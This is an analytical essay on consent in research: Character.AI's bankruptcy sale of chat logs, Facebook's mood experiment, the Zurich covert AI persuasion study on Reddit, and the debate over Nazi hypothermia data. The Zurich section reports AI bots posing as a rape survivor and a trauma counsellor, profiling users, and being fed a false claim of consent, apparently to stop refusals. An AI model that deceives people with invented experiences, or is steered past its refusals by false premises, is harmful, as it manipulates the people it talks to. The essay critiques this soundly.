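Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company planned to sell its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

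On 23 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, noting that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that the same policy already allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Even users who had read the policy carefully might not have known whether the promise not to sell or the permission to transfer applied in a bankruptcy.

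Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, made the first offer, bidding $10 million. Its contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it did not limit how the buyer could use or pass on the data, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

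Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will continue to run the platform, and the data will move so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

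Keeping conversations through a change of owner benefits users, many of whom would be upset to lose what they had built up over years. If every change of owner cancelled everyone's consent, a failing service could only shut down. But users shared their secrets with a company that had made certain promises, and those promises were part of what they agreed to.

The genetic testing company 23andMe faced the same dispute when it went bankrupt in 2025. It said that customers would keep the same rights and that both remaining bidders had committed to its privacy policies, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *States take legal action as 23andMe attempts to sell customer genetic information*. The states suing to stop the sale replied that even if the buyer kept the policies, this was still a sale of customers' data and not just a change of ownership, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Smirks and Pangs'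 original contract did not bind the buyer to the old policy, so it offered less than 23andMe's bidders had.

Consent to use a service can reasonably pass to a new owner who runs the same service under the same promises, if users hear about the sale in time to delete their data. It should not cover a new purpose. If the buyer wanted to publish the chats as a dataset, or sell them to a laboratory for training, it would need to ask users again. Excluding under-18 accounts removes some of the worst risks, but the data would still include children who gave a false age. The court could deal with much of this by making the privacy promises binding on the buyer and giving users a period to delete their chats before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

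## The r/changemyview experiment: AI persuasion tested on people who were not told

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich had AI models argue with members of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, without telling them. This was a field experiment, in which researchers change something in people's everyday surroundings and measure how they react, rather than only copying posts or chat logs that already exist. It caused a dispute similar to one a decade earlier, when Facebook experimented on its users' moods.

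### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows a selection of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether moods can spread between people who are not in direct contact. Software hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. For control groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

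People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and used negative words slightly more often. People who saw fewer negative posts shifted by a similarly tiny amount in the other direction. These are averages, so they don't show how the change affected someone who was already depressed.

Facebook did not ask these users for consent. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But people cannot learn from a general policy about a particular experiment, its risks or how to leave it.

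Kramer worked at Facebook, while Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. All three designed the study, but Kramer alone ran it and analysed the data. Cornell's ethics board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The board therefore did not consider consent, even though two Cornell researchers had helped plan and write up an experiment on nearly 700,000 people.

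The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014. "Emotional Contagion", a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an enormous outcry over the lack of consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside review. In July, PNAS issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* explains that the journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so. The journal's editor-in-chief was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

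Facebook's best defence is that it constantly tests changes to the News Feed, and that this test differed mainly in that the results were published. Punishing the company for publishing them might have led it to keep such tests secret.

### AI comments on a debate forum

Members of r/changemyview post opinions they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against them. If a comment changes their view, they award its writer a "delta" as public acknowledgement. The forum had about 3.8 million members in 2025, and its rules banned bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

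The Zurich researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes an almost fully automated process. Software left out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content.

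For one kind of reply, a model read the last 100 posts and comments by the person who had started the discussion. It guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation so that the reply could appeal to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to this model, which falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers may have written this to stop the model from refusing, but it suggests they knew that profiling people raises a question of consent.

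The team began with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had been shadow-banned, meaning other members could no longer see their posts (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The remaining 13 together posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day. The moderators counted about 1,700 AI comments in total.

Several accounts claimed experiences that no AI model could have had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment by a supposed male survivor of statutory rape, who said he was 15 and the woman was 22. Another account criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor.

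The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators announced it to the forum in late April 2025.

### What "three to six times" can support

The researchers reported that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They measured this by the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Type of comment | What the AI had to work with | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
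|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the three AI groups comparable with each other, but not with the human comments. People chose which posts to answer, and the human figure averages everyone who replied directly to a post, including those who wrote quick one-sentence replies. The AI answered only posts that suited its knowledge, and it submitted the best of 16 drafts. The researchers said the result held after they accounted for how quickly the AI replied.

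The researchers also compared the AI with individual members and found that its personalised comments earned deltas at a higher rate than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. This is a more demanding comparison, but these members still chose which posts to answer. A fair test would have randomly assigned each post to either an AI or an experienced person. The researchers wrote that the result was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, but deltas on one forum cannot support that claim.

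The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the more than half that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies had annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the excluded posts had led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 14.6% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. The missing posts could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

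A delta also doesn't show a lasting change of mind, because nobody checked whether the people who awarded one still held the new view a month later. Those people had asked strangers to argue with them, and voters who haven't may be much harder to persuade.

Some comments persuaded readers partly through false testimony. A reader who changed their mind because a rape survivor seemed to be speaking from experience was responding to an invented experience, not only to an AI's reasoning. The draft results do not separate comments with invented experiences from those without, so nobody can tell from them how much the lies contributed.

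The experiment provides little evidence that profiling users, the most intrusive part of the study, made the comments more persuasive. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between personalised and generic comments was about two posts out of 160.

It is also unclear how well the bots escaped notice. The researchers wrote that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But most of the original accounts were hidden within two weeks, and Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Other undisclosed bots may also have been active, so some comments treated as human may not have been written by people. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Reddit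 still asked for proof that a person was behind an account only if it already suspected a bot.

The results are good evidence that AI models available in 2024 could write comments that this forum's members found persuasive, but they do not show that AI is six times as persuasive as people.

### Ethics advice that did not bind

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but they did not mention the committee's reservations. According to Search Engine Journal, they also left out that they had broken the forum's rules.

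In April 2024, the researchers asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The researchers ran the study without telling participants and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

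The study also seems to have changed after the review. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee approved an experiment with values-based arguments, but that the researchers soon went further. The researchers' draft does not describe any of its three kinds of comment as values-based.

It is less clear whether they had to return to the committee. Under the committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), researchers "should" submit a change if they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's checklist. The Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), which appears to be the version in use at the time, asks whether people will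 take part unknowingly, whether researchers will mislead them, and whether researchers will ask them to reveal sensitive information such as political preferences. A team that had already answered "yes" to the first two questions could add profiling without changing an answer, because the third covers asking people about their politics but not guessing them.

The committee could not have stopped the study. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases or the human body, but not for research on persuasion. For other projects, the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) makes the project manager responsible and offers an optional review, which the manager may want for quality control or because a funder or publisher requires one. The policy recognises that studies can harm people who are deceived or don't know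 they are taking part, but it does not require review of such studies.

In the United States, a federally funded team that interacted with people in this way would have needed a review board's approval first, unless an exemption applied.

Advisory review fails when researchers badly want to run a study that the committee has doubts about, as happened in Zurich. It also let the researchers present their study as approved after ignoring the committee's advice. But there are decent reasons to keep review advisory, since many social science studies carry almost no risk and researchers may discuss problems more openly with a committee that cannot block their work. Universities could make review binding only for riskier work, such as studies that deceive people. The University of Basel now requires review for certain types of research outside Swiss human research law, including studies with minors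 or vulnerable people, according to its *University Ethics Committee*.

### The university's response

When the moderators complained, the University of Zurich replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university also defended the study, saying that the project yielded "important insights" and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. It said that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate.

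Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. News reports that spring did not mention a lawsuit. The university then promised to investigate further and to adopt a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. It does not appear to have published the results.

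Some of the faculty's rules now address cases like this one. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) includes a new question about whether a project might conflict with the norms of a community or online platform. According to the explanation, researchers will often need to work with the community's representatives. They may still depart from local rules if they carefully weigh and justify doing so. The faculty does not mention Reddit or explain why it added the question.

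The 2022 checklist told researchers to apply for the committee's approval if they answered "yes" to any of the main questions, but the 2026 version only recommends that they apply to register the study. The new checklist makes the forum's rules harder to overlook, but researchers could apparently still ignore the committee's advice. The questions still cover only sensitive information that researchers request from people, not traits they infer.

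### Did the test require secrecy?

The researchers argued that an "unaware setting was necessary" because participants in earlier persuasion studies had often been paid and knew someone was observing them, so their reactions might differ from those of people facing a covert influence campaign. Such campaigns could use the same models without asking for consent, and society needs to know how well they would work. The researchers also pointed out that members of r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views.

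That last point is a reasonable defence of trying to persuade members. However, they had asked people for those arguments, on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed bots. They had not agreed to let anyone profile them or tell them invented stories about rape.

Critics also said the experiment harmed the forum. Casey Fiesler, who studies online research ethics and co-wrote the Twitter survey, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they did not. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement carried by the AI Incident Database, said the researchers had also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the bots impersonated.

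Few of these critics would ban deception in all research. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told Ho that deception can be justified when a study has high social value. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, gives more specific conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than in daily life, the question should be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge should be worth having. She says researchers should tell participants about the deception as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They should also get permission from whoever looks after the community, much as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

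The Zurich study had a socially valuable question but did badly on the other conditions. Hurst thought posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, though she acknowledged that a committee might not have foreseen this. The moderators had not given permission and said they would have refused it.

The claim that no other method could answer the question is also doubtful. The researchers could have told the models not to claim personal experience, which would have removed the worst deception while keeping readers unaware of the AI. They could also have recruited members who agreed that an AI might write some of the replies to their posts over the next few months. Participants would have been somewhat more suspicious than usual but would not have known which replies were written by the AI. OpenAI had already used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive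 its models were, without posting anything there. This method avoids deceiving members, though it still uses their posts without asking them.

### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing means telling participants after a study that they were deceived, and why. In a laboratory, a researcher can do this before the participant leaves. Online, people may have stopped visiting the site, deleted their account or forgotten the conversation by the time the study ends. If the researchers rely on an announcement, they cannot know who has read it.

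Members of r/changemyview learned of the experiment from the moderators' announcement, but some people who had argued with the bots may never have seen it. The researchers could have sent everyone who had argued with the bots a private message with the AI comments, an explanation and a way to withdraw their data. Reddit later removed the comments, so a person who missed the announcement could no longer easily check whether a bot had persuaded them.

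The University of Zurich faculty's current guide, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers to explain a deception immediately after data collection ends. If they collected data covertly, for example with a hidden camera, they must also get people's written consent to use it.

Debriefing cannot undo all the effects of deception. Someone who confided in a supposed trauma survivor may feel worse on learning that no such person existed. That is a reason to avoid such deceptions, not to conceal them afterwards, which would also deny people any choice over their data.

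### What studies with consent have found

Studies with consenting participants had already partly shown how persuasive AI can be. In their own draft, the Zurich researchers cite experiments in which AI matched or outperformed human persuaders, and others in which it had lasting effects on people's opinions or persuaded them to act.

In experiments published in 2025, voters discussed candidates and a ballot measure with a chatbot they knew was an AI. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this work, reports that the chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy and gave specific evidence than when they discussed a candidate's personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The Zurich study has no comparable evidence of whether its effect lasted, because the researchers never followed up with the people who awarded deltas.

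Consent made that follow-up straightforward because researchers could contact participants again and ask what they believed. But people who agree to talk to a chatbot may be more open to it than most, and they are not scrolling past hundreds of other comments. The experiments also could not show how people react to an AI they believe is a person. The Zurich researchers were right that this was a gap, but it was narrower than the general question of whether AI can persuade people.

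### The decision not to publish

The moderators asked the researchers' university to prevent publication. The researchers at first kept pressing to publish, according to the University of Lausanne. By the end of April 2025 they had decided not to, and their university said they made that decision voluntarily. They also apologised and promised to permanently stop using the dataset.

The moderators opposed publication mainly because of its effect on future studies. They wrote that it "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers" and that withholding the findings was a reasonable consequence of violating a community, as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. This argument is stronger against academics than it was against Facebook, which could use its results to improve its product even if no journal accepted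 them. University researchers get much less from a study they cannot publish. Where ethics review is only advisory, a journal may also be the first outside body able to reject the work.

Withholding the results also respects the people involved, who never agreed to contribute to a paper. The moderators objected to publication, so going ahead would have meant using their forum without their agreement a second time.

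There were also arguments for using the results. The deception had already happened, and discarding the results did not reverse it. Platforms and election officials could use evidence about covert AI persuasion, while people who run influence campaigns can do their own tests and keep the results. The lead researcher had already been punished with a formal warning, though a warning may deter others less than losing a paper. The question of how far such reasons justify using wrongly obtained results is much older than this experiment.

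The study's main result remained public even after the researchers closed access to their draft. Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded, and in August 2025 Horizons still reported that the AI had been three to six times more successful than people. The public therefore has this figure without the full data or the peer review that might have led the researchers to correct the comparison with human comments.

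Publishing a paper with open data makes such corrections easier. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* attached a warning to the paper after its authors learned of problems in their public dataset. Their new analysis gave similar results, which the journal was still evaluating. Nobody outside the Zurich team can reanalyze the data behind the Reddit figures.

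Not publishing the paper was still the better choice, because the researchers could have avoided the worst of the deception, they ignored the committee's advice, and the comparison that made the study famous was weak. But they should publish a full account of what the bots told people. That would help moderators and ethics committees without rewarding the team for the persuasion results.

They could also have asked for consent afterwards and analysed only the conversations of those who agreed. The final results covered only 478 posts, so contacting the people who wrote them would have been far more practical than contacting millions of Discord users. The people who felt most deceived would probably have refused, which would have skewed the results. Individual consent would also not have resolved the moderators' complaint about the harm to the forum.

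## The Dachau hypothermia data: may results obtained without consent be used?

The Zurich researchers withheld their Reddit results, but scientists have sometimes used findings from far worse research. Doctors and philosophers have debated the use of such findings most fully in the case of experiments in which Nazi doctors froze prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp. Those experiments were torture and murder, and copying people's posts or photographs is not comparable, but the debate about them is useful because it separates questions that people often treat as one.

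### The experiments and their later use

During the Second World War, Germany was losing pilots who came down in the North Sea. *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021) reports that doctors at Dachau used 300 to 400 prisoners, mostly Poles and Russians, to study how people survive or die in extreme cold. They kept prisoners in tanks of icy water for hours or left them standing naked in freezing weather, and killed about 80 of them. They brought others close to death and then tried to revive them, for example in hot baths.

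Leo Alexander, a US Army major, preserved the results in a 1945 report. Caplan found that armed forces in many countries, including the United States, later used the information. Freedman (1995) notes in *Research, Unethical* that the journalist Kristine Moe counted at least 45 references to the experiments in medical literature by 1984. Gillam complained in The Conversation in 2015 that citations from the 1950s to the 1980s hid where the results came from.

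The debate became public in the 1980s because of Robert Pozos, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota in Duluth. He studied hypothermia in volunteers but could not ethically cool them to dangerous temperatures, as the Dachau doctors had done to prisoners. Pozos thought the Dachau results could help doctors choose between ways of rewarming patients. He planned to publish an analysis of Alexander's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but Cohen writes in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* that the journal's editor, Arnold Relman, refused. Pozos and Caplan then organised a conference in Minnesota in 1989, which some camp survivors attended.

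John Hayward, a biologist in Canada who tested survival suits for people on fishing boats, had already used the Dachau prisoners' cooling rates to estimate how long a suit would protect someone near death. He told Moe that he was reluctant to rely on the experiments but had no alternative, and that there would never be one "in an ethical world".

### Arguments against using the results

Some critics think that anyone who uses the results becomes complicit in the crime. Fink wrote in *Reject Nazi Data*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that a society that knowingly uses such data "tacitly endorses the means by which they were obtained". *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) develops this argument with ideas that go back to Thomas Aquinas. A person can share in a wrong by appearing to praise it or by failing to denounce it. Complicity also has degrees, and a researcher who deliberately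 chooses the dataset is closer to the crime than a patient who benefits from the research.

The usual reply to the claim that later scientists share the guilt for the killings is that nobody can help to cause something that has already happened. Freedman writes that the Nazis did not collect the data in anticipation of Canadian researchers using them a generation later, and that those researchers had the opposite purpose. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, a 2021 paper, also argues that a causal link to past wrongdoing is not enough to make present research unethical. This answers the charge of shared guilt, but it does not excuse an author who cites "immersion studies" without saying that the people immersed were prisoners, since that omission helps to hide the crime.

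A separate objection is that using the data disrespects the victims. *The echo of Nuremberg* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, opposes use on the basis of Holocaust victims' rights. The Nazis treated prisoners as material, and on this view, a researcher who reuses the results treats them as material again, still without their consent. Susan Vigorito, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz as a small child, objected even to the word "data", saying that she was the real data.

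Farahani and Janhonen discuss a proposal by the scholar Quinn that victims, or their families and representatives, should control the data. Using the data would then be objectionable only without their agreement. But people who spoke on the victims' behalf disagreed with each other. Immanuel Jakobovits, the British chief rabbi, thought that using the results would dishonour the dead further. Efraim Zuroff of the Simon Wiesenthal Center suggested that researchers dedicate their work to the victims' memory.

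The anaesthetist Henry Beecher made the best-known argument for refusing to reward abuse. In 1966 he described 22 studies that he considered unethical. They were by respected researchers who had published in leading journals, not by Nazis, as Harkness, Lederer and Wikler explain in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*. According to Ingelfinger's *The Unethical In Medical Ethics*, Beecher argued that editors should not publish improperly obtained data, even if valuable. He compared such a policy to courts' exclusion of evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally. Medicine would lose some knowledge, but Beecher thought this "less important than the far reaching moral loss to medicine" from publishing.

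He assumes that researchers want to publish and will behave better if they cannot publish results obtained through abuse. That is plausible for the academics he had in mind, but governments commissioned many of the worst experiments, and a journal's policy would not have stopped them. Freedman adds that refusing to use the results can punish patients instead of the people who did wrong. Deterrence is therefore a weak argument against using the Dachau data, except as a warning to later researchers.

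Freedman cites the philosopher Arthur Schafer's 1986 article "On Using Nazi Data: The Case Against" in connection with a more practical objection, that even if scientists could use unethical results that were exceptionally reliable and useful, most or all known examples would fail that test.

### Arguments for using them

Supporters of using the data point to people who are in danger now. If the results could save someone from freezing, ignoring them does nothing for the prisoners and may let another person die. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on wellbeing, see little difference between causing that death and failing to prevent it.

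Caplan accepts a limited version of this argument. He has argued that immorally acquired information may be used if there is no other way to save lives or to prevent disability or intense suffering. He does not accept national security as a reason, and points out that German doctors offered the same justification at their trial in Nuremberg.

Cohen illustrates the argument about waste with a doctor who kills one patient to obtain a heart for another. The killing is murder, but if the hospital throws the heart away, the second patient dies too. Cohen concludes that surgeons must transplant it. As Cohen recognises, the comparison supports using data only when the benefit is similarly clear. A heart transplant has a good chance of saving a particular patient, while a record of how prisoners cooled might help an unknown person in the future.

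Some people go further and say that using the results gives meaning to the victims' deaths. Farahani and Janhonen object that this measures people's worth by their usefulness, much as the Nazis did. In a 1998 report, which accompanies the AMA's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), the American Medical Association's ethics council pointed out that the claim that use redeems the suffering and the claim that it extends the evil both assume that later events can change the moral significance of past ones. The argument about waste avoids this problem because it depends only on what happens to the living.

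A third argument is that data carry no guilt. Alan Nixon wrote in *The Scientist* that rejecting valuable data because of an unsavoury source was muddled thinking. He was right that a crime does not make a measurement false. But as Farahani and Janhonen point out, critics object to how people use the data, not to the data themselves. The data's innocence does not entitle anyone to use them, just as a stolen painting's innocence does not entitle anyone to display it.

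### Moe's conditions

Moe asked medical journalists, Holocaust scholars and ethicists what to do about the data, and their answers ranged from excluding it completely to having no policy at all. In her 1984 article "Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?", she proposed that scientists use it only under three conditions:

- its scientific validity is clear;
- no other source of the information exists;
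- the scientist acknowledges the horror of how the Nazis obtained it.

The first two are hard to meet together. If nobody else has the information, nobody can check it against other results, and repeating the experiment is unthinkable. Hayward had a partial answer. The prisoners' cooling seemed to follow the same general pattern as cooling at milder temperatures. But that comparison tests the data only in the range where ethical research is possible, and he needed the data for lower temperatures. The prisoners were also emaciated, so they had much less insulating fat than most people on a fishing boat.

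The second condition was in dispute at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1988, when the agency was considering limits on phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics and pesticides. A draft analysis drew on Nazi experiments on French prisoners. Twenty-two EPA scientists protested, as Sholiton reports in *Scientists Debate The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis*, and the agency's head, Lee Thomas, rejected the data.

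Defenders of the analysis reasonably argued that although the prisoners' poor health made them unrepresentative of most people, the EPA wanted to protect the people most vulnerable to the gas. But the records omitted the prisoners' sex and weight, and the agency could also use animal experiments and the medical records of workers accidentally injured by the gas. Moe's condition does not specify how good such a substitute has to be. Cohen thought Thomas was wrong to reject human data while people lived near the factories.

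Moe's conditions also set no minimum benefit, so they could allow use for a trivial purpose. Cohen adds that the data must clearly be able to save lives. Farahani and Janhonen would require a minimum gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how well. They also want a board under UNESCO, including representatives of the victims, to approve each use. Moe's third condition gives the victims' representatives no say, since a scientist can acknowledge the horror without consulting anyone.

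### Were the data any good?

Most people in this debate assumed the results were valuable until Berger (1990) examined their scientific quality in *Nazi Science*. He found that the doctors had no orderly protocol and used inadequate methods, and that their report was full of inconsistencies. He also found evidence of falsification and signs of fabrication. Sigmund Rascher, who led the experiments, had a record of deception, and in 1944 the authorities arrested him on charges that included scientific fraud.

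In one inconsistency that Cohen describes, Rascher reported to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that prisoners took 53 to 100 minutes to die, but Alexander found times from 80 minutes to five or six hours in Rascher's laboratory notes. An estimate of survival time with an error that large could endanger the people who rely on it.

If Berger is right, the Dachau results fail Moe's first condition, and nobody should use them to treat patients or design equipment. But scientists reject any unreliable study for the same reason, so this doesn't settle what they should do with sound results from an unethical one. If unreliability were the only objection, the Dachau results would have been acceptable to use had Rascher kept honest notes.

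The evidence is against the claim, made by some critics, that bad ethics always produces bad science. Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust*, write that at least some of the most brutal Nazi experiments followed a recognisable scientific logic. The bioethicist Tom Murray told Sholiton that scientists take comfort in denying that any of the research could be valid, because it lets them believe they are incapable of such things. Beecher's examples of unethical studies came from leading medical institutions, and he would not have needed to argue against publishing valuable data from such studies if they never produced any.

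### Publishing, citing, building on and removing

People who ask whether scientists may "use" the Dachau data often have different decisions in mind. Freedman separates referring to data, relying on them in practice, and taking ideas from them for further research. He thinks the last is almost unavoidable once the data are known. Editors also have to decide what to print, and librarians what to keep. A strong argument about one of these decisions can be nearly irrelevant to another.

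| Decision | What matters most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new report | Whether refusal would discourage abuse, and whether patients need the findings | Relman turned down Pozos's analysis |
| Cite published work | Whether the reference reveals the crime or hides it | Moe found at least 45 references |
| Build on the findings | Reliability, alternatives and the harm that use could prevent | Hayward estimated survival times |
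| Remove the work | Respect for the victims, weighed against losing evidence | Libraries reconsidered an anatomy atlas |

Beecher's argument applies mainly to publishing, because an editor can still deny the researcher a reward. It is hard to apply in practice. Ingelfinger, who tried to follow Beecher's advice as editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that most cases were not flagrant, so editors had "to sort out the grays". One of his examples was a gallstone trial in which even patients on a placebo would have two liver biopsies.

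Publishing the results can also document a crime. Jay Katz of Yale wanted the Nazi experiments published in full, so that nobody could deny them, but he wanted the results never to be used. The physician Hartmut Hanauske-Abel also accepted full publication but thought that publishing excerpts condoned the experiments. Even Berger's article upset some readers. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal, criticized it for publishing the data it was supposed to ban. But Berger could hardly have shown that the results were unreliable without describing them.

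Refusing to cite the results makes sense for someone who also refuses to rely on them. By 1992, Pozos had concluded that scientists should not cite the data but should still have access to it, and he chose not to use it himself. If other researchers relied on the data and followed his advice about citation, their readers could not learn where it came from or check it. Caplan worries about this because information can become an ordinary part of medical knowledge while people forget its origin.

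Removing the original work does not remove its conclusions from later papers. Rascher's team saw prisoners' core temperature continue to fall and suggested that this could cause dangerous heart rhythms. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, a 2020 review, suggests that some of the Dachau conclusions survived and notes that many later papers warned against warming patients from outside. If libraries had destroyed Alexander's report, those warnings would still be in print, but doctors would find it harder to trace and question them.

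### Disclosure and the Pernkopf atlas

A common compromise is to allow use if authors disclose how the results were obtained. The ethicist Robert Levine proposed that journals publish sound but ethically questionable research with an editorial about the problems. The AMA's code is much stricter about cruel experiments. It says data from them should "virtually never be published", and makes an exception only if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data exist and people would certainly die if the data weren't used. Authors and editors must then describe what was unethical, give a compelling reason for using the data and show respect for the victims.

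Disclosing how the data were obtained addresses the charge of complicity through silence. It does less to avoid rewarding abuse, because the researcher still gets a publication, and it gives the victims no control. Cohen sees "more than a touch of moral hypocrisy" in condemning an experiment while using its results. He still accepts this when lives are at stake, provided the author describes the atrocities thoroughly rather than adding only a single disclaimer.

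This compromise has been tried with Eduard Pernkopf's anatomy atlas. *Medical Ethics in the 70 Years after the Nuremberg Code* (Czech, Druml and Weindling, 2018) records that Pernkopf, a Nazi and former rector of the University of Vienna, continued work on the atlas after the war. Its detailed paintings show dissected bodies, including those of victims of the Nazi regime. In 1997 the university sent libraries a letter that explained this and let them decide "whether and in what way" to use the book. *Body of evidence* describes how one library moved its copies from the open collection to its history of medicine collection, where librarians later used them to teach students about ethics.

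The AMA's council argued in 1998 that modern pictures and computer models could replace the atlas and were better for teaching. That may be true for students, but some surgeons still value the atlas for its accuracy, and a surgeon looking for one small nerve may have fewer alternatives than a student learning the muscles of the arm. Susan Mackinnon and Andrew Yee argued that certain paintings in it helped them save lives and improve patients' quality of life. When they asked whether they could keep using the paintings, Rabbi Joseph Polak responded with the Vienna Protocol, guidance based on Jewish law. It supports using them to help patients as long as people know whom they depict.

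Respect for the victims also matters more with these paintings than with a table of temperatures, because each painting shows somebody's body. Readers can learn this from a letter inside the cover, but people who see the images in other books won't see that letter. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that many publications have copied redrawn versions, often without mentioning the original.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

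The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, is an international statement of ethics for medical research. Under paragraph 36 of the current version, from October 2024, journals should not accept reports of research that did not follow the Declaration's principles. Public Citizen, a US campaign group, cited an earlier version of this rule when it criticised another international body's draft guidelines, which would only have required editors to "consider refusal".

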